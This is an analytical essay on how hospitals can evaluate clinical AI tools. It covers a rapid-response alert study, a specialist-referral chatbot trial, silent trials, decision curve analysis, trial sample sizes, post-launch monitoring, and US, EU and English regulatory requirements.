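A system that summons help for hospital patients had an even more striking result, but the evidence for it is weaker. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a 2026 study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals. The software, made by Epic, recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts a rapid response team when the risk is high enough. After the hospitals introduced it, the teams attended 37.5% of these patients' stays, up from 25.3%, and the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%.

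Xi (2026) rightly calls the result an association in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, because neither patients nor hospitals were randomly assigned to the system. The odds of death were 24% lower in the raw figures and 18% lower after the researchers adjusted for differences in patients' risk. Differences they didn't measure might shrink the reduction further. The hospitals also trained their staff and changed how alerts worked. Stephen O'Mahony, one of the study's senior authors, credited the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than to the algorithm itself.

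Waiting could still lead to avoidable deaths, even though the cause of the fall is uncertain. If the system accounted for only a third of the fall, it would still save one life for every 67 high-risk patients. The randomized trial of the warning system based on nurses' records makes some effect more believable, although it tested a different system on patients at much lower risk.

The New Jersey hospitals spent several years on the project and piloted the alerts at one hospital before rolling them out to the other ten. If the benefit is real, patients at those ten hospitals went without it during the pilot. But staff used the pilot to work out when to send alerts and to whom, and a hospital that skipped this work might have ended up with an alarm that everyone ignored.

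There is randomized evidence that a Chinese chatbot helps, but the benefit is smaller. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals. The chatbot asked patients about their symptoms before the appointment and wrote a report for the specialist. One group of patients used it alone, another used it with help from staff, and a third did not use it.

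Consultations took 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone, 28.7% less than the 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading the report, so they saved a little over a minute per patient overall. Having staff help patients use the chatbot made no clear difference, which matters for cost.

Some of the trial's other results favor the chatbot, but they rest on weak comparisons. Specialists rated its reports 3.69 out of 5 for coordinating care, compared with 1.73 for the usual reports, which gave only the patient's age and sex. Specialists in the trial also saw 15% more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside it, but that comparison was not randomized, and keener or faster doctors may have been more willing to take part. Patients waited about as long to see either group.

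Tao and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's health improved. A crowded hospital still has good reason to want the chatbot. Waiting a month would take up more of its doctors' time, but no one knows whether any patients would die as a result.

Before the trial, the team also ran a much cheaper test on 300 simulated patients, comparing the chatbot with a version that had received extra training on recordings of local consultations. The retrained version copied the local doctors' bad habits and failed to offer a needed diagnosis in 30% of cases. A hospital in a hurry could easily have launched it, because the extra training might sound like an obvious improvement.

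### Is adoption already too slow?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work no matter how fast models improve. They say organisations need time to change how they work, and safety requirements slow adoption further. If that is generally true, needless delay should be the usual mistake and premature deployment fairly rare.

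Waymo fits the argument well because it took 11 years to go from a research project to a public service, but the medical examples fit less well. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis alarm, Swedish regions adopted mammography AI before the final results, and Utah's experiment with AI prescribing grew from one company to four within about a year of the first agreement. These examples show that clinical tools can spread quickly, though they don't measure how many clinicians use AI or what they use it for.

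The speed of adoption probably depends on how much an organisation has to change. A taxi company needs cars, depots and permits. A hospital that already runs Epic's records system only needs to switch on a feature. Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, says that adopting the mammography AI mostly means connecting it to existing systems. Such tools can reach many patients before anyone has tested them locally.

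Slow adoption isn't necessarily careful. A hospital can spend two years on contracts and budget meetings and never check the software on its own patients. If it then deployed the software, it would have delayed any benefits by two years and still deployed prematurely.

### Underestimated models and overestimated deployments

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that people generally underestimated AI progress. This contradicts the assumption, common among people who worry about inflated benefits, that AI in general is overhyped. The general public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

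Todd was wrong too. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about how fluids flow.

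"Almost everyone" may be a little strong. Epoch AI, a research group, scored a different set of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecast was mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their one big miss was on a test of hacking skills, where they underestimated the result by 20 percentage points. Still, when these forecasters were wrong about what models could do, they tended to guess too low.

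Hospitals may still expect too much from what they buy, because forecasters were predicting test scores, and an accurate model is only the first step toward a healthier patient. Suppose managers expect next year's triage model to be right in 80% of written cases, and expect nurses who use it to be right in 80% too, up from 70% without it. The model is actually right in 95% of cases, but the nurses ignore much of its advice and reach only 72%. The managers underestimated the model's accuracy by 15 percentage points but expected nurses to improve five times as much as they did.

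Todd's own evidence shows a similar gap. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters expected but still a small share. He and most others correctly predicted no large effect on employment or economic output by now. AI companies' revenue also beat most forecasts, but it would be high whether the tools were very useful or customers merely expected them to be.

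So it is a mistake to cite Todd to show that a particular hospital is too pessimistic about its triage assistant, or to say that the assistant must be a disappointment because AI is hype.

### Old models in new trials

Such fast progress also means that evidence goes out of date quickly. The chatbot in Tao and colleagues' trial, published in January 2026, ran on a small version of GPT-4. The Penda trial, which found no clear benefit for patients, tested GPT-4o. METR's first study of programmers found a slowdown, but its second pointed to a speed-up within a year. A current tool may therefore perform better than a disappointing result published this year suggests.

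The size of the understatement depends on how much people act on the advice. As before, let r be a person's accuracy when the AI's advice is right and w their accuracy when it is wrong. If the AI becomes right in an extra share Δa of cases, and people go on treating its advice as they did, their accuracy rises by

(r − w)Δa

For the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, r − w was about 60 percentage points, so an AI that was right in another 10% of cases would raise their accuracy by 6 points. The gain for the very experienced ones would be a little under 4 points. If people ignore the advice, r equals w and a better model doesn't help them. Patients therefore benefit from a better model only if the people treating them rely on it, and that reliance also exposes patients to the AI's errors.

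Whether an old null result applies to a newer model depends partly on why the trial failed. If the old model gave bad advice, a newer one may well succeed, and rejecting it because of the old trial could be a worse mistake than deploying it. If people ignored good advice, as clinicians at Penda may have done, a newer model would have to change what they do, and benchmark scores don't show whether it would.

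Favourable results also go out of date. The women in the MASAI trial had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022, so if the vendor has updated its software since then, the trial did not test the version now on sale. The updated version is probably better on average, but it may miss different cancers.

There will nearly always be a newer model than the one in the latest trial. If a vendor answers every null result by pointing to the next version, no trial can refute its claim, and a hospital that accepts this answer once has no obvious reason to reject it the next time. The old result is a good reason to test the new version, and to do it quickly because delay can do harm.

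## What evaluation would correct the estimate?

A hospital that wants to test the latest version of its triage assistant will find few earlier tests to copy. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time under a publicly recorded plan. For three of those devices, the trial's main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

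These counts are probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues traced trials through links on the FDA's summary page for each device. A summary normally dates from authorisation, so it would miss any trial that began later. The review of colonoscopy AI that Zhou cited alone included 44 randomised trials, although some may have tested tools that the FDA never authorised. The survey also can't show that AI devices are tested less well than other devices, because nobody made the same count for devices without AI.

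Still, the FDA's records usually won't tell a buyer whether a device helps patients. Based on manufacturers' submissions, *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* found prospective testing for 5% of 717 radiology devices and testing with a human user for 8%. Most AI devices reach the US market because the maker shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to a product already on sale. The maker doesn't have to show that the new device helps patients if nobody showed this for the older one.

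### Testing the model before anyone uses it

The cheapest correction is external validation, which tests a system on data or sites that the developer did not use to build it. This guards against assuming that the system will perform as well on a hospital's own patients as it did on the developer's. Wong and colleagues externally validated Epic's sepsis alarm using only past hospital records. But staff have usually completed and corrected old records by the time anyone tests a model on them, while a model in live use may have only the half sentence a triage nurse has typed while the patient is still talking.

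A silent trial deals with that problem by running the model on real patients as they arrive, without showing its output to the staff treating them. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a children's hospital in Toronto did this with a model it had built to predict, from ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys, which ones had a blockage that would need surgery. The model's area under the curve was 0.90 on the fifth of the original data that the team had set aside for testing, but only 0.50, no better than guessing, on 523 kidneys scanned in late 2020.

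The model had labelled all of those kidneys as blocked, so a manager who asked only what percentage of blocked kidneys it caught would have been told 100%.

The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the blockage on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new ones as JPEGs raised the area under the curve to about 0.85. After retraining, it was 0.91 on another 711 kidneys. A test on more of the hospital's old images would not have exposed the fault. No child's treatment depended on the model while the team looked for the cause.

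Other silent trials have been less thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical scores such as the area under the curve, but far fewer checked the model's answers against what clinicians established about the same patients. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines for silent trials exist. Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the review and the Toronto trial, wants them to become mandatory.

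A silent trial doesn't show how people respond to the model. It could show that the triage assistant would have flagged a heart attack twenty minutes before the nurse did, but not whether the nurse would have believed the alert.

### When is an alert worth having?

External validation and silent trials both produce counts of right and wrong alerts, and somebody has to decide whether the right ones justify the wrong ones. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a formula for this:

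net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false ones, and n the number of patients. The threshold p is the lowest risk of disease at which a clinician would want to act. A doctor with p = 10% would investigate 10 patients to find one who is ill, accepting nine needless investigations for each useful one. A false alert therefore does a ninth as much harm as a true alert does good. Equivalently, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that, at 10%, missing a case is nine times worse than acting needlessly.

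Suppose that in 1,000 patients the triage assistant gives 30 true alerts and 150 false ones. With p = 10%, the net benefit is 0.030 − 0.150/9 = +0.013, equivalent to finding 13 seriously ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. If the assistant gives only 15 true alerts and the same 150 false ones, the net benefit is 0.015 − 0.150/9, or about −0.002, and the hospital would do better to ignore the assistant.

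The sign changes because a smaller share of alerts is true in the second case. In the first case, 30 of 180 alerts are true, so a flagged patient has a 16.7% risk, above the 10% that justifies acting. In the second, 15 of 165 are true, so the risk is 9.1%, which is too low to justify acting on an alert.

Being above zero isn't enough, because the hospital could also treat every patient as a possible case. Take Epic's sepsis alarm in Michigan, with 23 true alerts and 160 false ones per 1,000 stays, of which about 70 involved sepsis. Checking nobody scores zero by definition, and the other two policies score as follows:

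| Threshold (p) | Check the patients the alarm flags | Check every patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | +0.015 | +0.021 |
| 10% | +0.005 | −0.033 |
| 15% | −0.005 | −0.094 |

So a cautious doctor with a 5% threshold should check everyone, and one with a 15% threshold should ignore the alarm. Following the alarm is the best of the three policies only for thresholds between about 6% and 13%. Even in that range, the calculation overstates the alarm's benefit, because it counts every true alert as a gain, including those for patients whom staff would have noticed anyway.

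The formula can also include running costs. In Vickers and Elkin's method, the hospital states how many patients it would put through a *perfect* test to find one case. If the answer is 200, subtracting 1/200, or 0.005, for each use lowers the triage assistant's net benefit from 0.013 to 0.008. The result is the deployment rule, B − C − H, with each term measured in true alerts.

The area under the curve can't correct an overestimated benefit. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing a model's risk estimates by ten. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so its area under the curve is unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer now gets an estimate of 4% and decides against a biopsy.

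### Judging the same patient twice

The best way to find out whether people decide better with the AI is to have their decisions judged by someone who has examined the same patient and doesn't know which decision came after the AI's advice, as in the Nigerian study. Hiding the order prevents the judge from favouring or penalising the AI, and examining the patient avoids the distortions of judging from notes.

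A hospital could copy this design quite cheaply. The triage nurse records an urgency level, reads the AI assistant's advice and records a second level. A senior nurse who has assessed the patient separately then says which level was better. Until then, the patient has to get the safer of the two. The senior nurse's time is expensive, but the hospital needs fewer patients than in an ordinary trial because each patient serves as their own comparison.

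The judges must also agree more often than they would by chance. Two nurses who each approve 90% of decisions at random will agree 82% of the time. If two nurses with that approval rate agree 85% of the time, they score only about 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum of 0.80 for any scoring that decides whether an organisation deploys a system. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no agreement figure that corrects for chance.

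Caban also notes that flaws in an evaluation compound. If the test tasks keep 70% of what the evaluator wanted to measure, the simulated users keep 80% and the grading keeps 75%, only 42% remains. The percentages are illustrative, and Caban presents the result as a rough bound, but real evaluations do have such flaws. In one benchmark, a program that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

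### Drawing lots for the rollout

Even the best judge's ratings don't show whether patients recovered. To measure the assistant's effect on recovery, the hospital needs outcome data and a fair comparison group, and a staged rollout can provide both. A hospital group that already plans to install the assistant one site at a time can randomize the order and use the sites still waiting as the comparison. With enough sites, the group won't mistake the effect of keener staff or a mild winter for an effect of the software. The evaluation should start before staff come to depend on the tool.

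The difficulty is the number of patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in failures from f₁ to f₂, with the usual 5% test of significance, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²

A trial would need about 10,800 patients per group to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%. If the assistant's benefit is only half as large, so that the rate falls to 1.75%, the trial would need about 46,000 per group.

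Those figures are correct only if patients' results are independent, but a nurse's habits affect all her patients. The correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per nurse and ρ measures how alike their results are. With 100 patients per nurse and a ρ of 0.01, the requirement doubles to about 21,500 patients per group. If whole sites are randomized, m is the number of patients per site, so the correction can be much larger.

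Abulibdeh and colleagues want regulators to require more evidence in stages, ending with trials of at least 2,000 patients after authorisation. That may be enough for common outcomes. But if the failure rate is 2.0%, a trial with 1,000 patients per group would have only about a 13% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%, and would detect an improvement reliably only if the rate fell to about 0.6%. Requiring such trials could produce many null results for tools that work, and careless readers would take each one as proof that the tool is useless.

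Large trials are sometimes feasible, though. A hospital with 50,000 emergency visits a year sees 21,600 patients in about five months. The expense is in finding out what happened to each patient, which at Penda took thousands of phone calls. If the hospital already records the outcome, such as death or an unplanned return within three days, a trial that size might cost less than the software.

### Smaller trials and newer models

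Hospitals that are too small to detect an effect alone can pool their results. If ten hospitals each randomize 1,080 patients to each group, each has about a 14% chance of detecting the fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, but together they have an 80% chance, before allowing for clustering. They have to agree on the outcome in advance, and on sharing their results whatever they are. Maru and colleagues (2025) found that the findings of nearly 80% of completed AI studies were not disclosed within the three years of follow-up. If favorable results are more likely to be disclosed, the pooled estimate of the benefit will be precise but too high.

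A harder objection, which Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge, is that the version tested in a trial may be obsolete by the time the trial ends. One answer is to keep randomizing. The hospital gives each new version to a random half of shifts first, so it learns whether the update is an improvement.

Comparing each version with the previous one works well for choosing between versions, but less well for deciding whether to have an assistant at all. Adding up these differences gives a comparison between the newest version and no AI, but the uncertainty adds up too. After four equally precise comparisons, the standard error is twice as large as after one. Keeping a small group of patients without any AI avoids this. With 10% of patients in that group, detecting the same fall takes about 67,000 patients, compared with 21,600 in an even split, but only 6,700 go without the assistant instead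 of 10,800. Versions can share this comparison group only while care is otherwise stable, and the hospital would have to end it once the benefit is clear.

The other way to reduce the number of patients needed is to measure something more common than failure. If treatment errors are as common as they were at Penda (about 57% of visits without AI), about 700 patients per group are enough to detect a 13% relative reduction in errors, again before adjusting for clustering. So many studies stop at process measures because they need far fewer patients.

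An intermediate measure can safely stand in for the outcome only if earlier trials have shown that tools that improve the measure also improve the outcome, and by roughly how much. Correlation is weaker evidence. Higher adenoma detection rates go with fewer deaths from bowel cancer, but the additional adenomas that AI finds may be smaller and less dangerous than those that good doctors find and poor ones miss. *AI as an intervention* recommends that silent trials measure an early result correlated with the outcome of interest, which is sensible for choosing between models but would not settle whether to deploy one. For a triage assistant, the obvious measure is how long urgent patients wait for a doctor. That is a reasonable choice, but it still requires one large trial to measure how much each minute saved improves patients' outcomes.

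### Checking after the launch

A trial measures people as they were at the time. If nurses later stop checking the assistant's advice, or lose the skill to check it, the hospital's estimate of H will be out of date even if the software never changes.

One way to measure how well nurses check the AI assistant's advice is to plant errors in it. Airport security already does something similar. The scanning software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into an image of a passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. A hospital can't show wrong advice to a nurse who is treating a real patient, but it can include recorded cases with planted errors in nurses' training. About 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate the share that nurses catch to within 10 percentage points. If the assistant is wrong for 2% of patients, experts would have to recheck about 5,000 cases to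 find 100 natural errors. Nurses who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual, so the test is likely to overestimate how many errors they catch at work, and a bad result should be taken seriously.

Testing unaided skill is simpler. Each nurse assesses a set of cases alone before the launch and a comparable set every year afterwards. Hospitals are likely to skip the first test, but without it nobody can tell whether a nurse who assesses chest pain poorly has lost skill or was never very good at it. A control group of nurses who don't use the assistant would help to separate the tool's effect from ageing, staff turnover and boredom with the test.

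Few organisations seem to do much of this evaluation. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how health services oversee AI in use, found many papers recommending clear ownership and rules for retiring a model, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire one. In November 2026 the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track AI devices after hospitals install them, and began looking for hospitals to take part. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged buyers to decide beforehand how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

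### Deciding before the results arrive

An evaluation corrects an inflated estimate only if somebody acts on the results. Managers who have already announced a new AI assistant can usually find some number in a disappointing pilot that looks good enough. This is harder if they signed a statement before the pilot defining what would count as success.

For the triage assistant, that page might commit the hospital to expanding beyond the pilot only if at least 10 more urgent patients in every 1,000 see a doctor within 15 minutes. That figure should be the smallest benefit that would cover the cost and the expected harm under the deployment rule. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that, before building a system, teams compare the performance the task requires with the performance a model can realistically achieve. In the paper's example, moderately good speech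 recognition is fine for voicemail but not for transcribing a court case.

The page also needs a limit on harm, and the pilot has to be large enough to test it. Suppose the limit is 3 dangerous delays caused by the assistant per 1,000 patients. The hospital can be 95% confident of meeting it after 1,000 patients with no such delay, or after about 1,600 with one. A pilot of 200 patients is too small to show this. The limit should be lower if the pilot shows a smaller benefit than the managers expected.

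A stopping rule specifies when someone will check the results and how they will act on them. Without one, frequent checking produces false successes. If a hospital tests its results ten times at regular intervals and stops at the first one that is significant at the 5% level, an AI assistant with no effect has about a 19% chance of producing a significant result, and half of those results will favour it. Standard statistical corrections require stronger evidence at the early checks. The rule can reasonably make it easier to stop for harm than for success, since the consequences of a mistake are different.

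Whoever applies these rules should be independent of the seller. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, and 28 of the 34 used accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health as their main measure. A company can run an honest trial, and it often has money and data that nobody else has, but it should not be able to choose the outcome measure after seeing the results or withhold an unfavourable report. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure for outside evaluators to assess how an organisation built and runs a system, as well as the system's results. They tried it on a tool that labels business documents and on one that allocates housing assistance.

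Independence from the seller isn't quite enough, as Robodebt showed, because the buyer may want the good news just as much.

### What do the rules require?

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians needs no FDA review, because Congress excluded it from the definition of a medical device in 2016. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions, one of which is that it does not analyse medical images. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes another, that clinicians must be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on it. The exemption therefore depends on the assumption that clinicians will check the advice, which the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt.

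The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will generally not act against a tool that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. The day after issuing the guidance, the FDA withdrew an older document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

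The FDA may ask for more from generative AI, including LLMs. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to assess them before and after sale (*FDA Seeks Public Feedback to Inform Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). One idea, reported in PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026), is to require some devices to demonstrate competence at their intended clinical tasks, much as clinicians must. That would be a better test than an exam score, but it would still assess only the model.

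The paper would also sort devices by potential harm, based on how independently they act and how much damage a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the idea in its reply, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warns that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. Either error is hard to judge if nobody has to measure how useful the tools are.

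The European Union's AI Act lists emergency triage systems among its high-risk uses. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, declare the system's accuracy, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The Act mentions automation bias, but it doesn't require makers to show that patients do better with the system than without it. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A separate EU regulation does require medical devices to have a clinical benefit that outweighs their risks, but Antonissen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed evidence for a third of the certified AI products they checked.

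Benefit gets the most attention from the bodies that decide what a health service should pay for. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service in England, has evidence standards for digital tools. For tools that guide diagnosis or treatment, it expects studies that support the claimed benefits compared with current care, evidence that the benefits appear in practice, and an estimate of the effect on budgets. Together, these come close to B and C. But the standards are guidance, and a hospital can buy a legally marketed tool that has not met them.

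### Has evaluation changed any decisions?

The clearest example is the silent trial in Toronto, which led the team to repair its model before any clinician relied on it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an English evaluation that also began with a silent phase, and the results helped determine the software's settings and safety documents. In both cases, evaluation changed how an organisation would use a tool, but neither case involved a buyer deciding against one.

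In 2023, NICE reviewed AI software for finding suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays. It concluded that there was too little evidence for routine use and called for more research, but said hospitals that already had the software could keep it if they evaluated it. The government had announced £21 million that June for AI tools, including this kind, and went on to fund them despite NICE's conclusion.

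Decision curves have spread widely among researchers. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* reports more than 3,400 search results for the term in 2022. This shows that researchers publish decision curves, but not that hospitals consult them before signing a contract. Vickers and colleagues recall presenters at meetings who showed a decision curve and then admitted that they didn't understand it.

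The proposals for written commitments have even less evidence to support them. Holmes and colleagues want organisations to write a brief before evaluating a system, naming the outcomes that matter, the evidence each one needs, and the points at which managers will decide whether to continue. They illustrate this with a worked example of a rail company choosing software to screen job applicants, but the example doesn't test the method. Saxena and colleagues applied their method to six case studies. Kim and colleagues report that their procedure found specific problems in the two systems they examined, and call the evidence for the procedure early.

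Drug trials have used registration and stopping rules for decades, which gives good reason to expect that such commitments would help in medicine. A cheap study could test whether they would help with AI purchases. Before reading an evaluation's results, each manager would privately write down whether they intend to buy the tool and what benefit they expect. They would answer the same questions again after reading the results. If their estimates fell but their decisions stayed the same, the estimates were probably never the reason for buying.
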